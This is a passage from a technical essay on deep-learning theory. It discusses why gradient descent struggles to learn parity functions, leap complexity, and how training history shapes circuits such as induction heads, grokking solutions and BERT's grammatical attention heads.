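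For n = 100, 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. If g is typically around 1, the hidden subset typically changes the slope for a weight by about 2⁻⁵⁰, or 10⁻¹⁵. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic makes rounding errors of about 10⁻⁷ in numbers near 1, a hundred million times as large as this change. Random sampling also adds error, which shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples, so estimating the slope accurately enough would take about 10³⁰ examples, or about 40 trillion years on a computer that processed a billion examples a second.

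Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 10n ReLU units, which is wide enough to express every parity. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as n grew, and at about n = 30 the networks did no better than guessing in a reasonable time. They attribute this to uninformative gradients rather than to training getting stuck in a poor local minimum.

A network may still fit its training data. Abbe and Sandon generated images of a 13 × 13 grid in which each square was black with probability one half, and labelled each image by whether the number of black squares was odd or even. A network with three hidden layers learned to label all 1,000 training images correctly but did no better than chance on new ones. Linear algebra would typically find the rule from fewer than 200 images. Every square was relevant in this experiment, but a network's random starting weights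 contain no information about which squares are relevant.

### From one gradient to a whole training run

A tiny signal might still build up over many steps. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2020) prove that it cannot do so if each update also contains a little random noise. They compare training on the true labels with training on labels chosen by coin tosses. The two runs receive almost the same gradients, and the noise hides the difference. The accuracy of the trained network is at most

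½ + (J/σ) × (1/m + C)^(1/4)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each weight, and m is the number of fresh examples averaged in each gradient. J, the junk flow, is the total length of the gradient steps in the run with random labels. C is the cross-predictability, the average squared correlation between two target functions drawn at random. For parities, C is 2⁻ⁿ, because two random subsets are identical with that probability and otherwise their parities are uncorrelated.

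Suppose training takes 10,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.01, and the gradients in the random-label run have length 1. Then J is 100. If σ is 0.001 and each gradient is an exact average over all strings of 100 bits, the bound on accuracy is about 50.3%. If each gradient uses a single example, the final factor is about 1 and the bound does not limit accuracy. With these numbers, even batches of a trillion examples would be too small for the bound to limit accuracy. For batches of ordinary size, the evidence that networks fail on parity is mostly experimental.

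The theorem's conditions are therefore important:

- The subset is random, and the designer of the network does not know it.
- The input bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1.
- The loss depends only on the final label.
- Each gradient averages over all strings, or over a very large batch of fresh ones, and noise is added to each update.
- The network's size, the number of steps, the learning rate, the largest permitted slope and 1/σ grow no faster than some fixed power of n.

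Under these conditions, the barrier holds for any architecture and any starting weights. If the weights start at random, it also holds for a typical fixed subset, because all positions are equivalent under random initialization.

Abbe and Sandon explain why their result requires a limit on network size and some noise. With unlimited size, a designer could give the network a separate section for every possible subset. Without noise, the designer could set the starting weights so precisely that a tiny difference in an early gradient would grow into a large one. For large enough n, the barrier to learning holds for up to 2^(n/10) steps, even with a noise variance of only 2^(−n/10). The result describes how the difficulty grows with n, but it is of little use at n = 100, where 2^(n/10) is 1,024.

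Engineers often reuse a fixed set of examples. Kim and Suzuki (2025), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, extend the barrier to this case when S contains a fixed fraction of the positions. Their proof assumes a less natural kind of error, in which an adversary makes small changes to the gradients to hide S.

The barrier is closely related to an older result about statistical queries, which Michael Kearns studied in the 1990s. Each query returns the average of some quantity over all examples, with a small error, and the algorithm has no access to individual examples. To learn parities, such an algorithm needs either an enormous number of queries or extremely precise answers. A noisy, heavily averaged gradient is a collection of such answers. Linear algebra avoids this limit because it uses individual examples as exact equations, which can be added together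 to cancel unknowns.

None of this depends on an unproven assumption such as P ≠ NP. Gradient descent fails to learn Furman's pseudorandom functions only if modern cryptography is secure, and in that case no other efficient algorithm can learn them either. Parity is different because an efficient algorithm for learning it exists, even though gradient methods fail.

### Gradient descent as a way of writing to memory

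Abbe and Sandon also prove that if a designer can choose the network and its starting weights, stochastic gradient descent can learn anything that some polynomial-time algorithm can learn from a polynomial number of examples. It reaches almost the same accuracy as that algorithm, even with a small amount of noise, and the designer does not need to know the function in advance. This disproves the claim, common in informal accounts of the barrier, that no network of polynomial size can learn parity by gradient descent, whatever its architecture, starting weights and batch size.

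Their network works like a computer, with some weights serving as memory and other parts carrying out a fixed computation on that memory and the current example. The designer arranges the connections so that each gradient update changes the chosen memory weights in a controlled way and leaves the computing parts unchanged. The network can imitate any learning algorithm, because every such algorithm repeatedly receives an example and updates its memory. For parity, it can do the same linear algebra as before, receiving one new equation at each training step.

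Learning parities on n bits requires a larger network than computing them. According to Abbe and Sandon's *On the universality of deep learning*, a network of size about n² with on the order of log n layers is enough. The paper also cites an earlier result implying that a network with substantially fewer than n²/log n connections cannot learn parities in polynomial time from one example at a time, although much smaller networks can express them. The extra space is roughly the space needed to store n equations with n coefficients each.

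The construction works only with small batches. A gradient from one example can preserve that example's exact equation, but averaging over many examples mixes the equations and leaves almost no information about S. The broader claim is therefore correct for methods that use only noisy averages. Abbe and Sandon conjecture that training standard networks from random starting weights fails even without added noise when random networks have almost no correlation with the target function.

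They see no practical reason to train a network this way. The designer has already supplied the learning algorithm, and gradient descent only writes to memory. The theorem is still useful because it shows that the statement "gradient descent cannot learn this function" is incomplete without a description of the network, its starting weights and how the gradients are calculated. The barrier also doesn't limit what a trained network can work out from examples in its input. A language model that had already learned linear algebra could solve the game without changing any weights.

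### Gates that correlate with the answer

Most useful functions are probably easier for gradient descent to learn than parity. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks*, studied this difference in tree-shaped circuits, where each gate takes two inputs and feeds one gate above it. They found that a gradient-based method can recover such a circuit if every gate that matters is sufficiently correlated with the final label, a condition they call local correlation.

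Suppose gradient descent trains a small unit to predict the output of the circuit (x₁ OR x₂) AND (x₃ OR x₄) from x₁ and x₂ alone, with random input bits. If x₁ and x₂ are both 0, the label is always 0. For each of their other three combinations, the label is 1 three quarters of the time. The unit therefore learns to separate 00 from the rest, which is what the OR gate does, even though the OR gate's output was never its target. If the circuit is instead (x₁ OR x₂) XOR x₃, the label is 1 half the time for every combination of x₁ and x₂, so it gives the unit no signal for learning the OR gate.

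Malach and Shalev-Shwartz train a network in this way one layer at a time, starting from the inputs. They prove that the method recovers the whole circuit in polynomial time if the data satisfy local correlation and some further conditions. The network has the same wiring as the circuit, so the method has to learn what each gate does but not which inputs feed it.

A small change in the data can create local correlation even for parity. In one experiment, the label was the parity of 5 bits out of 128. A network with one hidden layer failed completely when each bit was equally likely to be +1 or −1, but learned the task perfectly when each bit had a 60% chance of being +1. With that bias, each bit averages 0.2. Multiplying the label by one of the relevant bits cancels that bit and leaves the product of the other four, which averages 0.2⁴ = 0.0016. For an irrelevant bit, the average is 0.2⁶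 = 0.000064. The difference is small, but a few hundred thousand examples are enough to detect it. With 50 relevant bits, the average for a relevant bit would be about 10⁻³⁴, so this amount of bias makes only short parities learnable.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz also show that for every tree of AND and OR gates, with or without negated outputs, some input distribution lets their method recover the circuit exactly. They construct this distribution by choosing a label and working backwards through the tree, picking at random among the inputs that make each gate give the required output. Networks with one hidden layer, bounded weights and any reasonable size cannot compute some of these circuits, so depth helps here and training can take advantage of it.

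These distributions are artificial, but natural images may have local correlations too. When Malach and Shalev-Shwartz gave a network a single 3 × 3 patch from each ImageNet photograph, the right label was among its top five guesses 2.6% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. Abbe and Sandon suggest that such correlations arise because the objects in a photograph are correlated with whether it was taken outdoors, which is correlated with whether the top left pixel is sky blue. In their account, even a randomly initialised network is likely to compute something slightly related to that pixel's colour, which gives gradient descent a weak signal to start from.

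### Parities with few relevant bits

Gradient descent can also learn parity on perfectly random bits if only a few of them matter. Barak, Edelman and colleagues, in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, tested 15 kinds of network on strings of 10, 20 or 30 bits with two, three or four relevant ones. For every combination of settings they tried, the network solved the task within 100,000 steps in at least 20% of runs with at least one learning rate. A few of the less robust networks also learned it, but only with larger batches.

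The number of steps grew roughly as a power of n, and the power increased with k. This is close to the best that a statistical-query algorithm can do. It also suggests that the networks were not searching blindly through all possible weights, which would take time exponential in n. Barak and colleagues also ruled out a random search through the possible subsets, of which there are only 27,405 when choosing four positions out of 30. Such a search would sometimes succeed almost at once, and none of their many runs did. The length of a run depended mainly on its starting weights and much less on which examples it received.

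The first gradient already contains some information about which inputs are relevant. A single ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1 is active when more of its inputs are +1 than −1. The slope for each weight depends on the average product of the label, that weight's input, and a value that is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if not. The label is the product of the k relevant inputs, so multiplying it by a relevant input cancels a factor and leaves a product of k − 1 bits, while multiplying it by an irrelevant input leaves a product of k + 1. Whether the unit is active is more strongly correlated with the shorter product, so the weights on relevant inputs get larger slopes.

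The difference is of order n^(−(k−1)/2), and detecting it takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples. For n = 100, this is about a million examples when k is 4 and ten billion when k is 6. Barak and colleagues prove that training succeeds from a particular kind of random start when k is even and the batches are large enough. In their experiments, training succeeded under much wider conditions than the proofs cover, including with batches of one example. They found that the power of n was higher for larger problems, so the 30-bit results may be too optimistic for longer strings.

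### Labels for the intermediate steps

Breaking a long parity into steps and telling the network the right answer to each can help it learn. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested this by giving a network k pictures of sloping lines and training it to report whether an odd or even number of the lines sloped downwards. When its only feedback was the final answer, the network learned the task for one or two pictures but failed with three, even after 20,000 training steps. When the researchers also told it which way each line sloped, it found a good solution within 2,500 training steps for every k they tried.

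Both versions of the task have the same solution, which the network could express, but the additional labels changed the gradients. The researchers measured the strength of the useful signal relative to the random variation between examples. Without the additional labels, this ratio almost vanished for three or more pictures.

Kim and Suzuki study the same idea in a small transformer that uses chain of thought, writing out intermediate results before its answer. For eight relevant bits, it computes the parities of four pairs, combines these into two parities of four bits, and combines those into the answer. Every step is an XOR of two earlier values, which are +1 or −1. A fixed function in the network computes this XOR by turning the average of the two values into their product. It gives +1 when the average is ±1, meaning the values are equal, and −1 when the average is 0, meaning they differ.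 The network therefore only has to learn which two earlier positions to average.

In the simplest version, called teacher forcing, the network receives the correct earlier results at every step during training. Kim and Suzuki prove that for large n, a single gradient update can then learn any parity in which k is a power of two. The network initially averages all the earlier positions. For each intermediate label, the product of the correct two positions always matches the label, while the product of almost any other two matches it only about half the time. With somewhat more than n² examples, the gradient distinguishes the correct positions from the others.

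The intermediate labels turn one huge search into many small ones. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose 32 relevant bits out of 64, but only 2,016 ways to choose the two bits for a step at the lowest level. The labels also reveal a great deal about S, and whoever provides them has to know S.

If the network has to use its own earlier results during training, an early mistake makes the later results wrong too. Kim and Suzuki prevent this with additional unlabelled strings. A level whose results hardly vary across these strings has not yet learned anything, so a filter sets all later results to zero. The network then learns one level at a time and needs log₂ k updates for k relevant bits, or five for 32 bits. It still receives the correct intermediate results as targets.

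They tested four versions on 64-bit strings, using more realistic training with small updates. With 32 relevant bits, the version that received only the final label made no progress. Adding labels for the intermediate steps improved the intermediate results but not the final answer. The version with teacher forcing and the version with the filter both solved the task. So for a chain of thought to help, the network also needed feedback on its steps and some protection from its own early errors.

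### Leap complexity

In all of these successful cases, the network can make progress by learning something much simpler than the whole function, then use it to find the next part. This fits Furman's suggestion that gradient descent builds programs in stages. The network cannot make progress this way on a long parity of random bits with only a final label, because the parity of any smaller subset of the bits is uncorrelated with the answer.

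Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, propose a way to measure the largest jump that a function requires. Any function of ±1 inputs is a weighted sum of products of those inputs. Suppose the products with nonzero weights use the sets of variables S₁, …, Sₘ. We put these sets in some order and count how many new variables each one introduces. The leap is the largest of these counts, in the order that makes the largest count as small as possible:

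Leap = min over orders of max over i of |Sᵢ \ (S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sᵢ₋₁)|

They conjecture that when only a fixed number of the d random input bits matter, an ordinary network needs about d^(L−1) steps of stochastic gradient descent to learn a function with leap L, or about d steps if L is 1. Each step uses one new example. The table gives the predicted number of steps for d = 100, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

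| Function | Leap | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 1 | 100 |
| z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 4 | 1,000,000 |
| z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆ | 3 | 10,000 |
| z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆ | 6 | 10,000,000,000 |

The first function is much easier to learn than the second, even though it contains the second and so looks more complicated. The network first finds z₁, which makes z₂ easier to find, and so on. Adding the product of three of the variables to the product of all six reduces the predicted training time by a factor of a million.

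In one experiment with 100 inputs, Abbe and colleagues trained a network on a sum of products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 variables, each product containing the one before. The network learned the products in that order. The error stayed nearly level for a long time before the network learned each new product, and then dropped.

The general conjecture remains unproved, and it allows exceptions when the weights in the sum take special values. Abbe and colleagues proved a version for a restricted class of functions and networks with one hidden layer, trained on normally distributed inputs with a modified form of stochastic gradient descent.

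Leap also helps compare the earlier ways of making parity learnable. A parity with few relevant bits has a small leap. An intermediate label that depends on two earlier values has a leap of two. Biased bits add shorter products to the function. For example, a bit that averages 0.2 can be written as 0.2 + u, where u averages zero. The product of five such bits then expands into a sum that includes each bit's u on its own, multiplied by 0.2⁴.

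Circuits with the same number of gates can have different leaps. The AND of four bits and the parity of four bits each need three two-input gates. Written as a sum of products, the AND includes each variable as a term by itself, so its leap is 1 and each bit is correlated with the label. The parity has a leap of 4, and none of its bits is individually correlated with the label.

### The reductionist's reply

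A reductionist such as Wyeth can correctly reply that these results concern the optimizer rather than the finished network. If an engineer set the weights of a parity network by hand, a diagram of XOR gates would explain how it worked just as well as if gradient descent had found them. A theorem about training cannot make an accurate description of a finished network false, and a network that failed to learn parity does not contain the parity circuit, so it is not a counterexample to the digital view.

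But if this reply is right, the existence of a small circuit does not explain why a network learned a function. The parity of 50 bits can be computed with 49 XOR gates whatever the training set, but whether gradient descent can learn it depends on the training set.

The reply is also in tension with Wyeth's advice to ignore the optimizer when studying its products. If researchers found a parity of 50 random-looking positions inside a network that had started from random weights, their knowledge of gradient descent, but not the circuit diagram alone, would give them good reason to suspect that the training had included more than uniformly random strings and their final labels. They could then check the training data for intermediate targets or strongly biased inputs.

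## What training history adds to an account of the finished network

Two trained networks with the same architecture and weights give the same output on every input and respond the same way to every intervention, however they were trained. A reductionist can therefore argue that training history may help researchers find a circuit but is not part of the explanation of how the circuit works. On this view, Saphra's warning in The Gradient that some components may be left over from early training is useful only as advice about method.

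Researchers often make claims about a circuit that go beyond the one network they studied, for instance that a task needs a certain number of neurons or that a component exists because it does a certain job. Several recent experiments test these claims by keeping the task the same and changing how the network learns it.

### One algorithm in circuits of different sizes

The modular-addition network of Nanda and colleagues is a standard example of grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but becomes accurate on unseen data only much later. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) asked what determines how many neurons the network's final method uses. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units to add modulo 31, using 60% of the 961 possible pairs of numbers.

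For their standard training they used Adam, a common form of gradient descent that divides each weight's update by the typical recent size of its gradient. They then changed one thing. The gradient for the weights coming into neuron j is a list of slopes gⱼ, and they call the length of this list, ‖gⱼ‖, the neuron's credit. Before passing the gradients of the first hidden layer to Adam, they replaced each one with

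g̃ⱼ = (gⱼ / ‖gⱼ‖) × ((1 − β)‖gⱼ‖ + βḡ)

where ḡ is the average credit in the layer. Setting β to 0 gives ordinary training, and setting it to 1 gives every neuron the same credit without changing the direction of its gradient. If two neurons have credits of 0.1 and 0.5, for example, both get 0.3 when β is 1.

To measure the size of the circuit, Sager and colleagues took the overall length aⱼ of each neuron's outgoing weights and calculated an effective number of neurons:

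(Σ aⱼ)² / Σ aⱼ²

Four neurons with equal outgoing weights count as four. If the lengths are 3, 1, 0 and 0, they count as 16/10 = 1.6.

| Training method | Effective neurons out of 256 |
|---|---|
| Adam | 154 |
| Seven other common optimizers | 120 to 157 |
| Deep feedback control | 235 |
| Nero | 252 |
| Adam with equal credit | 254 |

Deep feedback control replaces the usual gradients with signals from a controller that pushes the output towards the right answer. The Nero optimizer scales each neuron's gradient separately. Random starting weights mattered much less than the choice of method. With Adam, the standard deviation between runs was only about five neurons.

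All these networks added numbers by turning them into angles. A formula made of cosines, fitted to each network's scores on the training pairs, chose the right answer for every unseen pair, both for the network trained with ordinary Adam and for the one trained with equal credit. But the cosines explained only 57% of the variation in the ordinary network's scores and 42% in the equal-credit network's. With only the six strongest frequencies kept, the ordinary network was still right 86% of the time and the equal-credit network 69%. The two networks share a general method, but the equal-credit network spreads it over more frequencies and more neurons. It was also slightly less accurate on unseen pairs, at 97.6% instead of 99.8%.

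Outgoing weights can be a misleading measure, since rescaling a ReLU unit changes them without changing what the network computes. So Sager and colleagues also removed neurons one at a time and measured the effect on the correct answer's score. An index of how evenly these effects were spread (maximum 1) rose from 0.42 to 0.80 under equal credit.

The cause was weight decay. In the standard setup, training adds a term that shrinks the weights to the gradient, and Adam then rescales the total. If a neuron's gradient is tiny, the total consists mostly of the shrinking term, but Adam still takes a step of normal size, so the neuron's weights shrink toward zero. To test this, the researchers left the gradients alone and made each neuron's weight decay proportional to its credit. The circuit again spread over about 254 neurons. When they instead equalized the gradients and scaled the decay by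 the same factors, keeping the ratio between the two unchanged, the circuit stayed concentrated in about 147 neurons.

How a network was trained affects how small a circuit pruning can find in it. In a wider network with 2,048 units per layer, Sager and colleagues removed neurons for as long as accuracy stayed above 95%. This left 33 to 98 neurons after ordinary training and 138 to 229 after training with equal credit. The number depends heavily on how Adam handles weight decay, so pruning only ordinarily trained networks could give the misleading impression that the task needs fewer than a hundred neurons spread over a few frequencies.

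The effect may be small in many larger models. In a language model with 30 million parameters, 24% of the units were nearly unused after training with Adam and this kind of weight decay, compared with 0.9% after training with AdamW, a widely used variant that applies the decay separately.

### Changing the learning rule after grokking

Sager and colleagues also took a network that had grokked and switched it to equal credit. Within 300 passes through the training data, its circuit grew from about 60% of the layer to over 95%, and accuracy on unseen pairs stayed above 98%. A network kept on the ordinary rule stayed at 60%. The reverse switch worked much more slowly. After 30,000 further passes, a circuit that had started at 99% had shrunk to about 70% and was still shrinking.

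So the circuit's size depends more on the current rule than on the rule under which the network first learned to add. The slow reverse switch is a partial exception, because for a long time the network's size still reflected its earlier training.

The two kinds of circuit also learn new tasks at different speeds. The researchers retrained both on subtraction, which uses the same angles, and counted the passes needed to reach 90% accuracy:

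| Starting point | Passes through the data |
|---|---|
| Concentrated addition circuit | 640 |
| Distributed addition circuit | 1,540 |
| Random weights | 1,410 |

The concentrated network learned faster largely because it had spare neurons. When the researchers deleted the nearly unused ones before teaching it subtraction, which did not affect its addition, it needed about 1,200 passes. Networks they had made distributed by changing only the weight decay learned subtraction as slowly as the equal-credit networks. This partly supports the reductionist, because once we know how the circuit is spread over the neurons, knowing which rule spread it helps little in predicting how fast the network will learn.

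### Two networks that draw the same skull

A more dramatic example comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small network generated each picture, computing each pixel's colour from its horizontal and vertical position and its distance from the centre. Users chose the parents of each new generation from 15 pictures at a time. An evolutionary algorithm then altered the weights of the parents' networks and sometimes added neurons or connections. Users found thousands of interesting pictures, including a skull, without having to aim for a particular one.

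Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, rearranged the skull network into ordinary layers without changing its computation. They used gradient descent to train a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull. The two pictures look identical. Because each network's whole behaviour is a single picture, they could draw each hidden neuron's response at every pixel and see how the network produced the skull.

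In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists to the end. Different neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network has a patchwork of patterns that barely resemble a skull, and it becomes symmetrical only in its last layer. Kumar and colleagues call the evolved kind of representation unified and factored, and the trained kind fractured and entangled.

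They then varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, changing one weight opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture and usually broke its symmetry. They picked the examples to show each network at its best, but published the full set. The difference between the networks remained when the researchers changed the weights in random directions. It also remained when they tried other combinations of neurons, which they did because the disorder might have come from looking at single neurons when the meaningful units were combinations, as they are in superposition.

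Anyone with both sets of weights could have found all this without knowing where the networks came from. Kumar and colleagues use history to explain the difference. Symmetry appeared early in the skull's ancestry, between the 20th and 36th steps, and a face-like shape followed before anything like a skull. Later pictures inherited both. Gradient descent trained directly on the skull, so nothing required the network to learn symmetry first. The explanation is plausible, but they did not rerun the evolution without the early symmetry to see whether the skull's representation would have been fractured.

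Gradient descent is also not the only influence on how a network is organised. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the same evolutionary algorithm, without human choices and with a Picbreeder image as its fixed target, produced much larger networks than the originals. A fixed target may therefore matter more than the search method. Architecture matters too. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that how often gradient descent reaches a well-organised solution from a random start depends on the network's width and depth, and peaks at a particular size.

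Kumar and colleagues analyse only three Picbreeder images in depth, the skull and two others, which is weak evidence for a claim about neural networks in general. The network was trained on every pixel of the skull, so it could draw the image perfectly without representing the likeness between its two halves. A language model has to predict text it has never seen, so it benefits more from reusing what it has learned. Kumar and colleagues themselves suggest that training one network on very many skulls might produce a unified representation of symmetry.

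Their evidence from language models is mostly behavioural. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but each time gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They infer that it used different mechanisms for different objects. It could also have used one mechanism that received a poorer signal from the animal words. GPT-4 did not make this mistake, and they accept that they can't tell from its correct answers whether it has one mechanism or several that all work.

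*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) later tested whether this internal difference affects further learning. When retrained on a systematic variation of their picture, evolved networks forgot less of the original than networks trained by gradient descent. The gradient-trained networks forgot much less when the variation only multiplied the output by a constant, which any network of this type can do by adjusting its last layer. How much a network forgets therefore depends on whether the new task suits its internal organisation.

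### Suppressing a structure during training

Kumar and colleagues could only compare finished networks and suggest why they differed. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues intervened while a network was learning. They studied BERT, a language model that learns to fill in hidden words. Some of its attention heads focus on grammatical relations. If "nests" is hidden in a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, one head may attend to "ugly" and another to "builds".

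Evidence from finished models had left the importance of these heads unclear. Removing them did more damage than removing other heads, but that could happen if they were leftovers whose output later parts of the network had adapted to. Chen and colleagues also found that, among models trained from different random starts, those with more grammatical attention were no better at grammar.

When they looked at the course of training, they saw grammatical attention appear suddenly, between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Soon afterwards, the model improved sharply at telling acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones. To find out whether the first change was needed for the second, they added a term to the loss:

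loss = ordinary loss + λ × (attention between grammatically linked words)

A positive λ discourages grammatical attention and a negative λ encourages it. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three runs were:

| Grammatical attention | Loss on hidden words | Score on grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Discouraged throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
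| Discouraged for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

When the researchers penalized grammatical attention throughout training, the model's grammar never suddenly improved. Surprisingly, a brief early delay helped slightly, although the benefit was no longer significant after longer training. Chen and colleagues explain this by competition between strategies. A model that can't use grammatical attention finds another strategy at about 6,000 steps, and a short delay lets it learn some of that strategy first. If the delay lasted too long, grammatical attention never rose suddenly, even after the researchers removed the penalty. The worst time to remove it was while the model was switching to the other strategy.

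Studying the finished ordinary model could not have revealed this competition, or the limited period in which the model could acquire the structure. The evidence that grammatical attention is necessary is less clear. A model trained under a constant penalty still lacks that attention when it is tested, so it may score badly because the attention is useful for the test itself, whether or not it was a step towards learning anything else. The model's 67% is also well above the 50% expected from guessing, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the model eventually developed other ways to represent some of its grammatical abilities.

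Saphra, a co-author, told Quanta Magazine that if a structure is responsible for an ability, one might expect the two to arise together. But a structure can arise alongside an ability without being responsible for it, as *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) found with induction heads, the attention heads that continue repeated patterns. In ordinary training, these heads form abruptly, around the same time that language models get better at using earlier text. Some researchers had inferred that induction heads are the basis of in-context learning in general, including tasks such as completing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo". Copying cannot solve that task, because "Cairo" isn't in the prompt.

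Şahin and colleagues trained two models with a billion parameters each. They trained one in the ordinary way and gave the other no feedback on words it could have predicted by copying, which were 31.7% of the total. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model continued repeated random sequences correctly 93.7% of the time and the altered model 13.3%. Withholding feedback on the same number of randomly chosen words had almost no effect. By the end of training, the two models did about equally well on 34 tasks like the one about capitals, averaging 20.6% and 19.5%. When the answer never appeared among the examples in the prompt, the altered model did better, scoring 22.1% to the ordinary model's 15.1%.

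These scores are low, the main comparison uses one run of each kind, and the altered model still had one strong induction head, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that these abilities can develop without the sudden formation of many induction heads, although the two occur together in ordinary training.

### Tracing a circuit to its training data

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, asked which training texts make induction heads form. They estimated the influence of each text z with the formula

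influence of z = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

where f measures how strongly the head behaves like an induction head. The gradient ∇L(z) gives the direction in which the loss on z rises, so training on z moves the weights the opposite way, hence the minus sign. ∇f describes how those weights affect the head's behaviour, and H⁻¹ corrects for the curvature of the loss. The researchers calculated all this for the head's own weights only, over the part of training in which it forms.

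An estimate like this can be wrong, so they tested it by retraining small language models of 14 to 160 million parameters. Leaving out the most influential texts, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the heads. Repeating those texts made the heads form earlier. Leaving out or repeating the same number of random texts made little difference. Many of the influential texts were highly repetitive, such as LaTeX and XML code or strings of meaningless repeated characters.

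But the heads eventually reached similar strength whether the researchers removed or repeated the influential texts. Chen, Luo and Pan conclude that these texts mainly affect how quickly the heads form, and that the heads are a product of the data as a whole. Şahin and colleagues instead removed the feedback for copying from every text, and got far fewer induction heads. The models and methods differ, but the two results are compatible, because repetition is so common in text that a model can learn to copy even without the most repetitive documents.

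It would therefore be wrong to say "this head exists because of the XML files", even if those files had the highest influence scores. The researchers also applied the method to models with one and seven billion parameters, but they could not check those estimates in the same way because retraining the models was too expensive.

### Whether the final weights are enough

In all these experiments, the differences between networks lie in their weights. The reductionist's argument also applies to future learning, because in plain gradient descent the next weights depend only on the current ones and the next data. Adam is a slight exception because it keeps running averages of past gradients, which someone with only the final weights would not have.

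A network's weights are a much better guide to its future learning than its outputs are. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model on both languages, until the two models' outputs were almost the same. When they trained both on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model. A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

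An auditor who knew this history would know to test for Korean. An auditor with only the weights could still discover the hidden ability by training a copy of the network on Korean, but would have no particular reason to choose Korean over any other language or skill. The history helps because nobody can yet read such abilities directly from the weights.

*When does a network's training history predict its future learning* (2026) measured how well small networks with 42 different training histories learned a new task in 100 updates. Adding a summary of the history did not improve on predictions from the network's current state, though the uncertainty was large, with an interval from 92% worse to 8% better. In a second set of 1,560 training runs, history was a better predictor of the final error after 12 passes through the data, when it beat the current error on held-out data by about 30%,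 but this advantage had gone by 48 passes. The results suggest that history is most useful early in training, before the network's current state has become informative.

Sometimes the training history can even be recovered from the finished network. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that after a language model was fine-tuned in six stages, its average activations for material from each stage lay along a straight line in the order of training. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of image networks on the same tasks in opposite orders, then gave both the same further training. The two networks in each pair came to behave alike but still had measurably different internal representations.

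Other networks lose such traces. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) shows that, under certain conditions, deep linear networks trained by stochastic gradient descent all reach the same internal representation, apart from rotation and scale. *Learning the identity* (2026) finds that, in simple models, the noise in stochastic gradient descent favours characteristic internal structures from many different starting weights. In these cases the starting weights hardly matter, but the learning rule still helps to explain why a network has this structure when many others would compute the same function.

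### Questions the weights cannot answer

Suppose an engineer sets the nine weights and biases of the XOR network by hand, and gradient descent reaches exactly the same numbers in a second network, which started out computing OR. Any circuit diagram that is accurate for one is accurate for the other, and we can't tell from the numbers which network was trained. But if the training data had not included the input (1, 1), the trained network would have gone on computing OR, as the worked example at the beginning showed. The engineer's network would have been the same, since it had no training data.

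To answer a question about retraining, we need to know the starting weights, the data and the learning rule, but we don't need a record of every step because we could in principle run the training again. In practice, researchers often don't know the starting weights or the order of the data, and different choices produce different models. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore ask how changing the data would alter the range of models that training might produce. Biderman and colleagues had earlier distinguished this question from questions about a single model's actual run.

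Explaining why a component exists also requires its training history. The weights of an ordinary modular-addition network show that about 84 neurons in the first hidden layer are nearly unused, but not whether this was always the case. The training record shows that all the neurons had outgoing weights of similar size when the network first fitted its training data, and that the circuit became concentrated during the long delay before the network could handle unseen pairs. The record alone would not have been enough to identify weight decay as the cause, so Sager and colleagues had to change the learning rule and train again.

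A training record can also mislead if researchers don't test the later model. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) followed attention heads that favour copying in OLMo-2-7B, a language model with public checkpoints. The heads' direct contribution to the model's answers peaked after 9 billion tokens (words or word pieces) of training and had fallen by more than 85% after 336 billion. Yet silencing copying heads had as large an effect after 1,049 billion tokens as after 168 billion, so they still played some role, even though the decline alone would suggest they were vestiges.

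## Whether theory can predict which circuits form

Saved checkpoints can show when a structure appeared in one training run, but predicting which structure will appear requires a theory. Learning mechanics mostly predicts aggregate quantities such as the loss. Several recent results concern circuits more directly, but most replace gradient descent with an idealised learner that is easier to analyse.

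### Very wide Bayesian networks

One such learner draws the weights at random and favours the networks that fit the data, which is a form of Bayesian learning. It more easily learns functions that random weights are more likely to compute. In *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, Vaintrob and Hänni (2026) ask which functions this learner can learn when the network is extremely wide.

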